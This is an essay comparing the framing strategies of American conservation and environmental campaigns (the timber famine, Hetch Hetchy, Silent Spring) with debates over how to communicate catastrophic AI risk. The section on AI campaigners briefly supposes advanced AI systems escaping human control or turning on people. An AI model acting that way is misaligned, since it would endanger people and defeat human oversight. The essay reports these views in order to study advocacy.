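# Does the history of environmentalism show how to frame the risks of AI?

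## The comparison and what it would have to show

Environmentalism is the mass movement against pollution and ecological damage that grew in the United States from the 1960s. It followed a quieter effort in the early 1900s, when American conservationists, mostly inside the federal government, argued for careful management of forests, rivers and soil. The campaigners of the 1960s and 1970s spoke instead of poisoned air and water and, often, of whether humans would survive. They won a large following and a series of federal laws.

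People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe now face a similar choice of language. They can present AI as a powerful technology that needs competent rules, or as a threat to everyone's life. Some of them look to environmental history for advice and draw different lessons from it. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites the climate movement as one that told the public about existential stakes without setting off a wave of attacks on oil executives. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder new to the field, treats American climate politics as a warning about what happens once a cause becomes identified with one party. The record is long enough to supply an example for almost any recommendation, so the examples are of little use until someone says what they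 would have to show.

### Two messages about one river

A frame is the way a message defines a problem and what is at stake. In a much-used 1993 definition, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, the communication scholar Robert Entman describes framing as selection. A writer makes some aspects of a situation prominent and leaves others out, which favours one definition of the problem, one cause, one moral judgment and one remedy. A frame need not contain anything false, so advocates who refuse to exaggerate can still choose how to frame the same facts.

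A management frame presents a problem as one of using something wisely, through expert rules and gradual policy. A crisis frame presents it as an urgent threat to civilisation or human survival. Take an invented river below a paper mill, where the fish are dying. A management message might run:

> This river supports a mill, two towns and a fishery. It can go on supporting all of them if the state limits what the mill discharges, tests the water every month and tightens the limits as better equipment comes into use.

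And a crisis message:

> The river is dying, and we drink from it. The mill's owners have known for years. A people that poisons its own water will not last, and if we do not stop the dumping now, there will be nothing left to manage.

The same fish counts could accompany either message. In the management message, no one is to blame, the loss is a smaller catch, and the person who has to act is an official who issues permits. The crisis message includes a culprit and a deadline, and calls for every reader to do something.

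Many real messages fall between the two. A warning that mill waste is making the town's children ill is alarming, but it concerns a proximate harm, one that people can see in their own lives, rather than the end of civilisation. Anyone who classes every alarming message as "crisis" will credit apocalyptic warnings with results that came from warnings about proximate harms.

### Conservation, preservation and environmentalism

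Conservation was the movement for the planned and lasting use of natural resources. It flourished from the 1890s to the 1910s under the forester Gifford Pinchot, who insisted that "the first principle of conservation is development". Preservation, the cause of the naturalist John Muir, aimed to keep wild places free of economic use. Its landmarks include the founding of the Sierra Club in 1892 and of the National Park Service in 1916. Environmentalism came half a century later, in a change that the historian William Cronon places in the mid-1960s, and addressed pollution, pesticides and radiation as well as scenery.

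EBSCO's *Conservation and preservation*, a short reference article, presents the three as successive stages, but they overlapped. In Coates (1993), *In Nature's Defence*, a survey for British students of America, conservation and preservation run side by side for decades, and sometimes the same person supported both. Harold Ickes, interior secretary from 1933 to 1946, pursued national parks as enthusiastically as the giant Grand Coulee Dam. Preservation also provided most of the continuity between the old movement and the new. Preservationists mostly used neither of the frames above, and talked instead about beauty, patriotism and spiritual uplift. This matters for the comparison because an account in which Americans moved from management to crisis leaves out this third way of talking, which drew crowds of its own.

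### What AI campaigners fear, and why they disagree about saying so

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reduces the core worry to two steps: many experts expect AI systems far more capable than people fairly soon, and there is a good chance that people will be unable to control what those systems do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, lists other routes to disaster, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to kill on a large scale, or a dictator or company using one to seize power.

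No such catastrophe has happened with AI. The case for worrying rests on forecasts, expert opinion and the behaviour of present systems. A speaker has to decide how much of this evidence to present to an audience that cannot see the danger for itself.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks most of his colleagues say far too little. In Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and that timid proposals look fishy: if everyone is about to die, why ask companies for an annual report? Amodei draws nearly the opposite lesson from 2023 and 2024, when, in his view, sensational voices with a quasi-religious vocabulary made a backlash inevitable. (Backlash here means organised opposition, or a loss of support or credibility, that a campaign itself provokes.)

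The two differ less on style than they seem to. Soares's "courage" concerns what people say, and he is happy for them to be polite and to admit that a senator may disagree. The Center for AI Safety likewise advises against hyperbole, although it also organised the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), which ranks the danger beside pandemics and nuclear war. Soares and Amodei disagree mainly about the size of the risk, which environmental history cannot settle. Soares offers "this is your most likely cause of death" as a model of plain speech. Amodei thinks that AI systems turning on people is a real possibility but denies that theory shows it to be even probable. Anyone who shares Soares's beliefs will therefore find mild language dishonest, while his own language will seem unsupported to people who agree with Amodei.

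History has more to offer on whom to persuade, and with what arguments. For about a decade, wealthy donors funded an inside strategy, which works through experts, officials and company staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and described a recent turn to popular online video. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) recommends that campaigners talk to that wider public about jobs and children, because extinction did worst of the themes tested. Anton Leicht, a commentator interviewed by Transformer, fears that a popular movement built on such themes would drop extinction altogether and squander the experts' credibility. AI campaigners also face a suspicion that other campaigners do not face in quite this form, because a warning of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, as Serazio (2026) points out in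 *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the debate's many factions, stresses that the audience does not divide neatly into believers and sceptics.

### The argument from precedent

The case for learning alarm from the environmentalists has four premises:

1. The environmental movement changed its frame, from management to crisis.
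2. The new frame caused the mobilisation that followed.
3. The mobilisation produced policy worth the backlash it provoked.
4. AI is like the environment in the respects that mattered.

If all four premises hold, AI campaigners have a reason to use a crisis frame. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the opposing argument that crisis talk ruined climate policy and so will ruin AI policy. That argument requires that crisis talk changed climate policy, that it did more harm than good, and that the two cases are alike in the relevant ways.

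**Did the frame change?** The premise that environmentalists turned to alarm after the war has to be tested against what leading organisations, popular writers and officials said in each period, and it has good support. Coates calls gloom and pessimism "new quantities" in the post-war movement, where older conservationists had trusted human ingenuity to make the earth ever more productive. By 1966 the biologist Barry Commoner was calling for a new conservation movement "to preserve life itself". The premise would fail if alarm had been just as common before, or if the later movement mostly talked about something else, and some examples count against it on each point. As early as 1864 the scholar and diplomat George Perkins Marsh wrote that the earth was "fast becoming an unfit home for its noblest inhabitant". In the 1950s the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and the economist John Kenneth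 Galbraith helped to make the environment a cause for liberal Democrats without any appeal to survival. *Give Earth a Chance* (Rome, 2003) recounts their complaints that a rich country had filthy streams and shabby parks. Galbraith's most famous passage describes a family who drive an air-conditioned car to a picnic beside a polluted stream. So the premise seems right if it means that crisis talk became much more common, but not if it means that such talk was new or replaced every other concern.

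The premise that the new frame moved people needs evidence most and has the least. It would be supported if the crowds came after the message, and if people who heard the crisis message responded differently from similar people who did not. It would be weakened if people turned out just as readily for other messages, or if they were persuaded by the hazard itself. Both happened at least some of the time. In the 1950s preservationists mounted a huge campaign against a dam at Echo Park, inside Dinosaur National Monument, and won it by arguing for the sanctity of the parks. Rome describes thousands of suburban homeowners who saw detergent foam come out of their kitchen taps, and they hardly needed a frame to recognize that something was wrong.

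**Was the policy worth the backlash?** A law counts in favour if it would not have passed without public pressure, made a measurable difference, and outlived a change of government. Coates offers a suggestive contrast between the early 1900s, when Congress was reluctant to pay and conservation depended entirely on presidential and federal leadership, and the 1980s, when support in Congress and the country was wide enough to frustrate a hostile administration. Laws that officials were going to pass anyway count against, as does opposition that blocked some later and larger measure. The fair comparison is with what a calmer campaign would have achieved, not with no campaign at all. But a calm campaign may also provoke backlash. In 1878 John Wesley Powell, soon to head the US Geological Survey, published a sober report on the arid West that urged careful planning and limits on settlement. Critics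 denounced it as pessimistic and un-American, and the government shelved it.

We can't tell whether AI resembles environmental problems in the ways that matter until we know what made the environmental campaigns work. If they worked because people could smell polluted rivers, the comparison fits lost jobs and faked videos but not extinction. Radioactive fallout is a more hopeful precedent for those who warn of unseen dangers. Nobody could taste it in milk, yet it became a public issue, and in 1958 scientists in St Louis formed a committee to inform citizens about it. But unlike extinction from AI, fallout was already present, and laboratories could measure it. The people giving the warnings also differ, because some of those who warn about AI also build it. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has imagined the three biggest oil companies all being the work of people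 deeply worried about climate change. He suggested that an onlooker might think something was going wrong.

### Four questions for every case

Environmental campaigns differed so much in subject, period and country that they are hard to compare without a fixed set of questions. Four will do:

- What did campaigners say was at stake?
- Who was moved to act?
- What policy followed?
- Who fought back, and with what result?

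The answer to the opening question has to come from what people said at the time. Later environmentalists looked for forerunners, and Coates warns that they made thinkers such as Henry David Thoreau seem more consistent, and greener, than they were. "Who was moved to act" means people who joined, marched, voted or sued, since expressing concern in an opinion poll takes no effort. It also means particular groups. Rome's essay discusses liberals, middle-class women and young radicals, and *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, from his later book on the first national environmental demonstration, adds scientists and the older conservationists. Policy includes treaties and court rulings as well as statutes, and whether anyone enforced them. The opponents were not always in industry. According to Coates, big business often found Pinchot's conservation congenial, and the fiercest critics of that conservation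 were often ordinary people.

Even with full answers, it would be hard to isolate a frame's effect, because frames changed together with much else. For example, Rome reports that the Sierra Club had 7,000 members in 1950, and that membership doubled in the 1950s, doubled again by 1965 and tripled by 1970. (That implies about 84,000; Coates gives 135,000 for 1970, but both put the surge in the 1960s.) Magazine coverage of the environment rose by more than 300 per cent between the late 1950s and the late 1960s. A frightening new message spread over the same years, but Americans also grew richer, younger and better educated, and took more holidays outdoors. Industry produced new hazards, and ecologists gave the public a new way to understand them. Rome thinks that wealth, new hazards and ecology explain why the movement arose after the war but not why it took off in the 1960s, and he looks to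 the decade's politics and protest to explain the timing. The message may be a further cause, but it may also be partly an effect, since frightening books sell best to readers who are already worried, and editors print more of what sells.

AI politics has already produced a small example of the problem. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. Soares had urged the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that blunter language would have made things worse. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary red tape because nobody had told them what it was for. He concedes that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views". That would have required seeing how a blunter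 bill fared in the same circumstances, and historians of the 1960s can't rerun events with a different message either. The closest they can get is to study campaigns in which the message changed while wealth, press and science stayed roughly the same, or in which the message stayed the same while the response changed.

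## The national forests and the Hetch Hetchy dam, 1891 to 1916

For most of the nineteenth century the American government tried to get its land into private hands as fast as it could. By 1900 it had disposed of more than a billion acres, over half the area of the 48 contiguous states, and it did little to enforce the conditions of sale. Coates repeats a favourite story about a man whom a timber baron hired to claim some Idaho forest as a farm. The man buried a sack of potatoes, built a house about four feet square, dug up some of the potatoes and ate them. He then swore that he had built a cabin and eaten his own crop, and he owned the land two days after making his claim.

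The national forests began as an exception to this policy. The Forest Reserve Act of 1891 let the president keep public woodland off the market by proclamation. Benjamin Harrison reserved 13 million acres within a month, all of them west of the Mississippi, and by 1897 the total had grown to 40 million. But Congress had not provided for managing the reserves. According to the Forest History Society's *American Forests* (2016), the reserves met considerable opposition because nobody knew how people would get water, grass and timber from them.

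Congress responded in 1897 with an act that gave the reserves, which were not intended as parks, three purposes: to protect the forest, secure "favorable conditions of water flows" and provide a continuous supply of timber. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service*, Bernhard Fernow, the German-born forester who ran the government's small forestry division, had recommended much the same in 1891, with scenery and wildlife as secondary concerns.

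Pinchot succeeded Fernow in 1898, but another department controlled the reserves until 1905, when his agency became the Forest Service and took them over. It ran the reserves, which came to be called national forests, somewhat like a landlord. Stockmen needed a permit to graze their animals and, from 1906, paid a fee for each one. Lumber companies could buy standing trees but not the land. Timber sales earned little at first, partly because the industry pressed the service not to flood the market.

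Pinchot's rule for choosing between competing uses was "the greatest good to the greatest number for the longest time", as he worded it in *The Fight for Conservation* (Pinchot, 1910). The better-known version ends "in the long run". He had added the part about time to an old slogan and was proud of the addition. He still put the present generation first and did not want Americans to hoard resources for their descendants. He thought leaving a useful resource idle could be as wasteful as destroying it. The rule is hard to apply because someone still has to decide how to weigh scenery against water supply.

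The historian Samuel Hays, in a 1959 book on conservation and the "gospel of efficiency", argued that the movement was mainly about who should make decisions. Earlier historians had mostly accepted Pinchot's own picture of a democratic crusade against the trusts. As Coates summarises him, Hays saw a modernising and essentially apolitical programme, whose leaders wanted to move decisions from politicians to experts. Some of the politics fits this account, since parts of the timber industry supported the reserves because they expected them to limit new competition and steady the market. Smith, in *The Value of a Tree*, a study of how Muir and Pinchot addressed the public, explains that ordinary people often opposed the programme because small ranchers and farmers realised that only wealthy ranchers and timber corporations could afford the leases.

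Hays gives a good account of what the Forest Service did and who found its work convenient, but a poorer one of how its founders talked.

### The timber famine

In January 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt addressed the American Forest Congress, a meeting in Washington of lumbermen, railway managers, miners, stockmen and foresters. Much of the speech, which the U.S. Forest Service's *Forest Preservation and National Prosperity* reprints in part, is about managing forests as a resource. Roosevelt said that forests were for use and not "bric-a-brac", and that the movement to look after them should come from the businesses that needed wood. But he also warned that if the destruction went on at its present rate, "a timber famine in the future is inevitable". He departed from his prepared text to accuse the lumbermen, whom he had invited, of "skinning" the land. Forest History Today's *Time, Fire,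 & Taxes* (2005) calls this grandstanding, since some of the lumbermen already supported conservation.

By Roosevelt's presidency, the prediction that the country would run out of timber was forty years old. Frederick Starr had forecast a "national famine of wood" in 1865, and a volume of the 1880 census estimated that the white pine, the main building timber of the Northeast and the Great Lakes states, would last eleven or twelve years at the current rate of cutting. These forecasters had some reason for alarm, as loggers cut down the forests around the Great Lakes within a few decades. Roosevelt made the warning official, telling Congress in his *Annual Message to Congress (1907)* that the country was "unquestionably on the verge of a timber famine". According to a newspaper report, *Threatened Exhaustion of the Timber Supply*, Pinchot expected the supply to last 20 years, or perhaps 25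 if the trees grew well. Scientific American's *Proposed Government Forest Preserves* repeated an estimate that the hardwood would last sixteen years.

In *The Fight for Conservation* Pinchot wrote that Americans had timber for "less than thirty years at the present rate of cutting". The book's opening chapter shows the kind of arithmetic behind such figures:

> years left = standing timber ÷ (yearly consumption − yearly growth)

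The Forest Service estimated the standing timber at 1,400 to 2,500 billion board feet (a board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and an inch thick). Americans used about 100 billion a year and the forests added 30 to 40 billion, so the supply shrank by 60 to 70 billion a year. On the most favourable figures, the timber would last about 42 years (2,500 ÷ 60), which Pinchot described as "little more than a single generation". On the least favourable, which he didn't work out, it would last 20 years (1,400 ÷ 70). His figure of thirty years falls between the two. He admitted that such estimates are "almost inevitably misleading", but he thought this one too hopeful if anything, because consumption was certain to "increase enormously".

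Pinchot also told readers that when the forests failed, mining, railways, building and farming would all cost more, and so would food. He called the waste of natural resources the third great crisis of American history, after the Revolution and the Civil War, and said that a nation which destroyed its resources would suffer "poverty, degradation, and decay". He blamed "the special interests" and, less harshly, thoughtless citizens.

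Roosevelt's last annual message, in December 1908, was even more frightening. *Theodore Roosevelt's Cautionary Tale* (Lewis, 2005) describes how Frank Meyer, a plant collector for the Department of Agriculture, returned from three years in China with photographs of bare mountains and of rivers that had turned into beds of gravel. Roosevelt attached the photographs to his message, which no president had done before. "When the soil is gone, men must go," he wrote, and he predicted that what had happened in northern China, Palestine and North Africa would "surely happen in our country" unless Americans showed forethought. Lewis reads this as an argument that the future of American civilisation was at stake.

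This is crisis talk, and it came from the two men whom historians most often cite as managers. Their remedies were still those of managers, such as trained foresters, planned cutting and a commission on waterways. So a message can combine a frightening account of the problem with a rather dull account of the solution, and the premise that environmentalists moved from management to crisis again needs qualifying. The thing in danger did change by the 1960s. Pinchot feared for the nation's prosperity, but did not suggest that the human race might die out. He was optimistic if people would listen, and thought that with good management the United States could one day support several times 200 million people.

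The alarm seems to have achieved little. In his 1908 message, Roosevelt asked Congress to pay for his Inland Waterways Commission and to put the national parks under the Forest Service, and Congress refused both. Pinchot boasted that few people knew what conservation meant in 1907 and that by 1910 it was "a household word". He was not a neutral judge, although he and Roosevelt did bring the state governors to a White House conference on the subject in 1908. Women's organisations also took up conservation, and Pinchot's mother chaired the conservation committee of the Daughters of the American Revolution. Some of their reasons had little to do with natural resources. In 1910 the organisation's president general told a national conservation congress that women had a right to insist on conserving the supremacy of the white race as well as soil, forests and birds. Coates thinks that the public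 cared less about Pinchot's programme than about saving beautiful places.

### Why the wood did not run out

The timber famine never came. American lumber consumption peaked in 1906, the year after Roosevelt's speech to the lumbermen, and then began a long decline. The country's wood use fell from more than 500 board feet per person in 1905 to fewer than 200 by 1970.

The Forest History Society attributes much of this to prices. The real price of timber rose about fivefold during the nineteenth century, while the prices of competing materials held steady or fell, so buyers switched to those materials. Coal and then oil replaced firewood, which provided over 90 per cent of the nation's energy in 1850 and about 10 per cent in 1920. Steel and concrete replaced wood in many structures. Higher prices also made it worth saving wood that people had left to rot in the forest or wasted at the sawmill.

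Pinchot's formula does not include price. He expected lumber to become much more expensive, but he treated the increase as part of the suffering to come, not as something that would lead people to use less. Roosevelt had considered substitutes and dismissed them. He told the Forest Congress that iron ships had not reduced the amount of wood used in shipbuilding, because the yards now built so many more ships, and he was sure that demand for wood would keep rising. Experience had supported that view until almost the time he spoke.

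The railways are the clearest example of what went wrong. In the late nineteenth century they took between a fifth and a quarter of all the timber Americans used, much of it for the wooden ties under the rails. Each mile of track needed more than 2,500 ties, and an untreated tie rotted in five to seven years. Pinchot reported that the railways' best engineers did not expect ever to find a satisfactory substitute for wood. They were more or less right for that period, but the companies reduced their need for wood by soaking the ties in preservatives, which made them last far longer. By 1920 they were treating virtually every new tie, and by 1960 the railways used a fifth as much wood as in 1900.

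Meanwhile farmers stopped clearing forest, after clearing an average of 13.5 square miles a day between 1850 and 1910. In 1910, 27 per cent of American cropland fed horses and mules. Cars and tractors gradually replaced the animals, which freed that land to grow food for people. After 1935, better seed and fertiliser raised yields per acre. Trees grew back over abandoned fields across much of the East.

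The warning of a timber famine may have helped to prevent one. Around 1900, wildfires commonly burned between 20 and 50 million acres a year, and the conservationists made fire control a national policy. But timber consumption began to fall when the Forest Service was only a year old, too soon for its work to explain the change. The national forests did not make up for a shortage either. At the start of the Second World War they supplied less than 2 per cent of the nation's lumber, because private owners turned out to have plenty.

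The failed forecast may not have done Pinchot's cause much harm with the public, because his thirty years did not run out until 1940, when the Forest Service was well established. The lasting effect seems to have been on the foresters. The U.S. Forest Service history cites the historian David Clary, who thinks fear of a timber famine helps to explain why the agency found it so hard, decades later, to accept a smaller timber programme. Critics later found the same neglect of prices and substitutes in *The Limits to Growth*, the best-known forecast of the 1970s.

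### Western opposition

Much of the backlash against conservation came before the alarm, so the alarm cannot have caused all of it. In 1877 Carl Schurz, a German-born interior secretary, accused the lumber barons of stealing whole forests and proposed federal reserves. His opponents complained of "Prussian methods", and politicians from the timber states withheld money for enforcement. In 1897 President Grover Cleveland reserved 21 million acres on the advice of a commission that Muir and Pinchot had both worked with. Timber, mining and railway companies were furious. Muir, who was still Pinchot's ally, summed up their complaints in Harper's Weekly as "Let us steal and destroy in peace."

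The most serious defeat came in 1907, when Congress amended that year's agricultural spending bill to bar the president from creating forest reserves in several western states without its approval. The 1891 act had given presidents that power, and these were the states where it mattered most. Roosevelt had to sign the bill by 4 March. Before signing, he reserved another 16 million acres, which became known as the "midnight forests" and, according to the editors' notes to his 1907 message, enraged his western opponents. Later that year he asked for grazing permits or leases on some 300 million acres of open public range, where anyone could graze animals without limit. Congress had already ignored a similar proposal from his Public Lands Commission.

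Westerners objected mainly to control from Washington, and probably would have done so even if Roosevelt had described the forests more politely. But the campaign's language made some enemies. Pinchot recounts a "nearly successful" attempt in about 1908 to stop the Forest Service from publicising its work in the press. He also noticed that attacks on the service increased markedly after it warned of a growing monopoly in water power. By his account, the warnings that drew attacks were those that named a culprit, and he mentions no comparable reaction to the timber figures.

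Pinchot lost his own post after making an accusation of this sort. William Howard Taft succeeded Roosevelt in 1909, and Pinchot soon accused Taft's interior secretary, Richard Ballinger, of favouring private claims to public coal land in Alaska. Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910. Coates thinks the two sides agreed on a good deal, since both wanted the coal mined and differed over how, when and by whom. The episode also showed the weakness of an inside strategy. Pinchot's influence had depended on his friendship with Roosevelt, which Coates considers unique for the head of an agency, and he had no such influence with Taft. Taft also cancelled the world conservation conference that Roosevelt had been planning.

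But the national forests and the Forest Service survived, so they count as policy that outlived a change of government. It is less clear whether the policy kept its purpose. In Smith's view, the service later gave up Pinchot's careful management, began to serve corporate interests, and let companies keep logging public land, often irresponsibly.

### Hetch Hetchy

Hetch Hetchy was a mountain valley inside Yosemite National Park, and San Francisco wanted to dam it. The city argued that it needed the water to grow, and that a public reservoir would free its people from private suppliers who would overcharge them. Pinchot had been making this kind of argument for years. The interior secretary granted the city's request in 1908, but the project also needed an act of Congress, and in 1913 Pinchot, by then out of office, became its chief advocate there. He testified that the benefits of a reservoir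 far outweighed the valley's value as a place of beauty. His rule clearly favored the dam, because several hundred thousand people would drink the water and few of them would ever see the valley.

Muir rejected the whole idea of weighing the dam's benefits against the loss of the valley, rather than disputing the result. In his 1912 book *The Yosemite*, he wrote that people might "as well dam for water-tanks the people's cathedrals and churches". He had spent years telling magazine readers that "tired, nerve-shaken, over-civilized people" went to the mountains to recover, and he now asked the same readers to defend the valley as a temple. His message had villains but no forecast of shortage or collapse. Nobody would go hungry if the valley flooded, but the loss would be complete, and people could visit the valley to see what was about to disappear.

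The campaign against the dam was national, and newspapers far from California printed editorials supporting it. Congressional offices received many letters. Robert Underwood Johnson, Muir's friend and publisher, worked against the bill both publicly and privately. The women's conservation groups, which had generally been loyal to Pinchot, broke with him over the dam. Smith reports that Muir's readers overwhelmingly wanted to save the valley, but mostly as a refuge from city life. Few accepted his belief that nature had value apart from human use.

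In private Muir was more flexible than his public writing suggests. He wrote to Roosevelt in April 1908 that he was "heartily in favor" of a water supply for San Francisco from the Sierra Nevada, even from the same river, as long as the works stayed outside the park. He also accepted that Yosemite needed roads and hotels. So the practical question was whether the city should have to find its water outside the park, which was narrower than a choice between water and wilderness, and sacred language did little to help answer it.

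The bill, the Raker Act, passed the House in September 1913 by 183 votes to 43 and the Senate in December by 43 to 25. President Woodrow Wilson signed it on 19 December, a year before Muir died. About half the members of the House did not vote, which may mean that the outcry had made less impression there than the campaigners hoped. San Francisco had an obvious need, a specific plan and the support of the country's most famous conservationist. The valley's defenders were numerous but scattered, and most of them stood to lose only the chance of a holiday there.

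In 1916 Congress created the National Park Service, with instructions to leave the parks "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations". The preservationists' defeat over the Hetch Hetchy dam may have helped bring this about, though the parks might well have got a service of their own without it. The defeat had shown that a valley could be in a national park and still have no agency whose job was to defend it, and some of the same people kept working. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, which represented more than three-quarters of a million women, campaigned for the new service, and the head of its conservation committee, Mrs John Dickinson Sherman, wrote 700 personal letters in 1916 alone. But Lewis presents the act as the end of a different argument, over whether the Forest Service should run the parks. Congress already resented that agency's growing power and had turned down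 Roosevelt's plan to give it more.

The new National Park Service did not get Hetch Hetchy back, and it did not end proposals for dams in protected places. Conservationists were campaigning against one at Echo Park in the 1950s. The defeat also did not turn Muir's readers into a lasting mass organisation. The Sierra Club, which he had helped to found, was still small in 1950.

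## Silent Spring and the ban on DDT

Muir had asked his readers to defend a valley that few of them would ever see. Half a century later Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and best-selling nature writer, wrote about a harm that people could look for at home, by checking whether there were still robins on the lawn. Her book *Silent Spring* (1962) was about the synthetic insecticides that farmers, foresters and householders had begun using since the Second World War. The best known was DDT, which had protected soldiers and civilians from typhus and malaria and which many Americans regarded as a miracle.

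Others had criticised DDT before Carson did. In 1945, several national magazines published articles raising concerns about it, and Reader's Digest turned down Carson's proposal for one. In 1957, the Department of Agriculture launched huge spraying campaigns against the gypsy moth and the fire ant. Fish and birds died, farmers protested, and a group on Long Island went to court to stop the spraying. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials announced that a weedkiller known to cause cancer in rats had contaminated some of the cranberry crop. *Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) concludes that readers and the press were well prepared for Carson's book.

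### The dead town

Carson's *Silent Spring* opens with a fable about a town "in the heart of America", with orchards, trout streams and so many birds that people travel to see them. Then the cattle and sheep sicken. Children fall ill at play and die within hours. The birds vanish, the apple trees blossom but no bees come, and patches of a white powder that fell some weeks earlier still lie in the gutters. Carson writes, "The people had done it themselves." She admits at once that the town does not exist, but adds that each of its misfortunes had really happened somewhere, though not all in one place.

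Rachel Carson wrote the fable that opens *Silent Spring* for general readers, because she feared the science would put them off, according to *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, 2007). The fable won over literary critics but appalled many scientists.

The next chapter compares pesticides to nuclear fallout, which readers already feared. Strontium 90 from nuclear tests falls with the rain, passes from the soil into grass and grain, and lodges in human bones. Pesticides, Carson wrote, also lie in the soil and pass from one living thing to another. The comparison showed readers how pesticides could reach them as well as drawing on their fear, since scientists in St Louis had recently found strontium 90 in children's baby teeth and people knew that a poison they could not see might be in their food. Environment & Society Portal's *The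 Power of a Book* notes that *Silent Spring* happened to appear as Americans were learning that the drug thalidomide had caused terrible birth defects abroad.

Carson also used a full crisis frame. She called chemical contamination, along with the possible extinction of mankind by nuclear war, "the central problem of our age", and asked whether anyone could believe it possible to lay down such a "barrage of poisons" without making the earth unfit for all life. She blamed specialists who saw only their own problem, and an era in which people seldom challenged "the right to make a dollar at whatever cost".

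Carson's demands were modest by comparison. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," she wrote. She objected that people who knew little of the dangers were handling these chemicals, that others were exposed to them without consenting, and that hardly anyone had studied the effects beforehand. She wanted the public to have the facts and then decide.

### From robins to people

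Besides the imaginary town and the fate of all life, *Silent Spring* presented a good deal of field evidence, much of it about birds and fish. *Use of Pesticides* (1963), a review by the President's Science Advisory Committee for John F. Kennedy, covered some of the same cases. Towns in Wisconsin and Michigan sprayed their elms with DDT to control a disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves and survived with the poison in their bodies, and robins ate the worms and died. At Clear Lake in California, the water contained 0.02 parts per million of TDE, a close relative of DDT. The plankton contained 5 parts per million, or 250 times as much, the fat of the fish contained hundreds to thousands, and grebes that ate the fish died.

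Carson used the deaths of robins, a proximate harm, to warn of a much larger harm to people. The inference was easy to follow, because people also take in DDT with their food, and by then Americans with no special exposure carried about 12 parts per million of DDT and its by-products in their fat. But it was the weakest step in her argument. The committee thought that poisons built up less in human food, because the chain that produces it has only two or three links and growers can control them. It cited volunteers who had swallowed up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day for months with no apparent ill effects, though it warned that nobody could predict the long-term effects from so small a study. Krupke and colleagues wrote in 2007 that there was still no unequivocal epidemiological evidence that DDT causes cancer in people. They also describe a reviewer who checked 23 of Carson's more striking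 examples and figures in 1964. He found the facts "essentially correct", but thought she had been quite selective and that her interpretation was sometimes "rather elastic".

### The industry's campaign

The New Yorker began printing extracts from *Silent Spring* in June 1962, and the chemical companies responded before the book came out. Velsicol, the only maker of the insecticides chlordane and heptachlor, threatened to sue the magazine. *Velsicol Chemical vs. Rachel Carson* (2010) describes a five-page letter that the company's lawyer sent to Carson's publisher, Houghton Mifflin, listing her alleged errors. The lawyer hinted that critics of pesticides wanted to reduce the West's food supply to "East-curtain parity", meaning the level of the communist countries. Velsicol never sued. Carson had expected trouble, and according to *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer* she had asked for lawyers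 to check the manuscript line by line and had insisted on libel insurance.

In October the chemical company Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of Carson's fable. In the parody, a world without pesticides succumbs to famine and disease. The National Agricultural Chemical Association hired a public relations firm and warned editors that favourable reviews could cost them advertising. Krupke and colleagues put the association's spending at more than $250,000, while the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* gives $25,000. The larger figure comes from Carson's biographer Linda Lear, and the smaller may be an error.

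Much of the criticism of Carson was personal. Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* quotes the reviewer in Time, who called her case "hysterically overemphatic". Ezra Taft Benson, a former agriculture secretary, wrote privately that she was "probably a communist", and wondered why a "spinster" should worry about genetics.

Historians disagree about how the press treated Carson. Mart finds most of the coverage overwhelmingly positive, whereas Krupke and colleagues list unfavourable reviews in Time, Newsweek, The Economist and numerous newspapers. The campaign against the book did not stop it from becoming a bestseller, and may have kept the story in the news for longer. In April 1963 CBS television broadcast a programme that set Carson against Robert White-Stevens, a chemical company executive who said that following her teachings would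 return mankind to the Dark Ages. Between 10 and 15 million people watched, according to National History Day's *"The Silent Spring of Rachel Carson" Broadcast*, a student history page, which also says that her calm manner helped to contradict the attacks. The next day Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution, including the regulation of pesticides.

The attacks probably helped Carson more than they hurt her, but they can't explain the government's interest. Kennedy had already told reporters in August 1962, before the book was out, that officials were examining pesticides, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". The industry also had future sales to protect. Its trade association told members that sales prospects were promising because farmers treated only 15 per cent of the country's planted acreage. The Entomological Society of America surveyed the public in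 1962 and again in 1963 and found no statistical change in opinion on the need for insect control or the use of insecticides. The society had an interest in that result, and people can want insects controlled and still want less spraying, but the survey is still a reason not to take a bestseller as proof that public opinion has changed.

### Ten years to a ban

Kennedy released his science committee's report on 15 May 1963. The panel insisted that pesticide use had to continue. It also reported that bird deaths had approached 80 per cent in some heavily treated areas, and that tolerances for several common pesticides were based on inadequate experiments. It wanted the government to reduce the use of persistent pesticides, except to control disease, with the goal of eliminating them. It acknowledged that people had been "generally unaware" of pesticides' toxicity until *Silent Spring*.

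The journal Science called the report "a fairly thorough-going vindication" of Carson's thesis, but said critics could fairly accuse her of going beyond scientific knowledge in order to shock. Silent Spring, written largely in a crisis frame, had thus led to a report in a management frame, full of monitoring schemes and labelling rules. At Ribicoff's hearings that June, Carson asked for strict control of aerial spraying and the eventual elimination of persistent pesticides, which was close to what the panel wanted.

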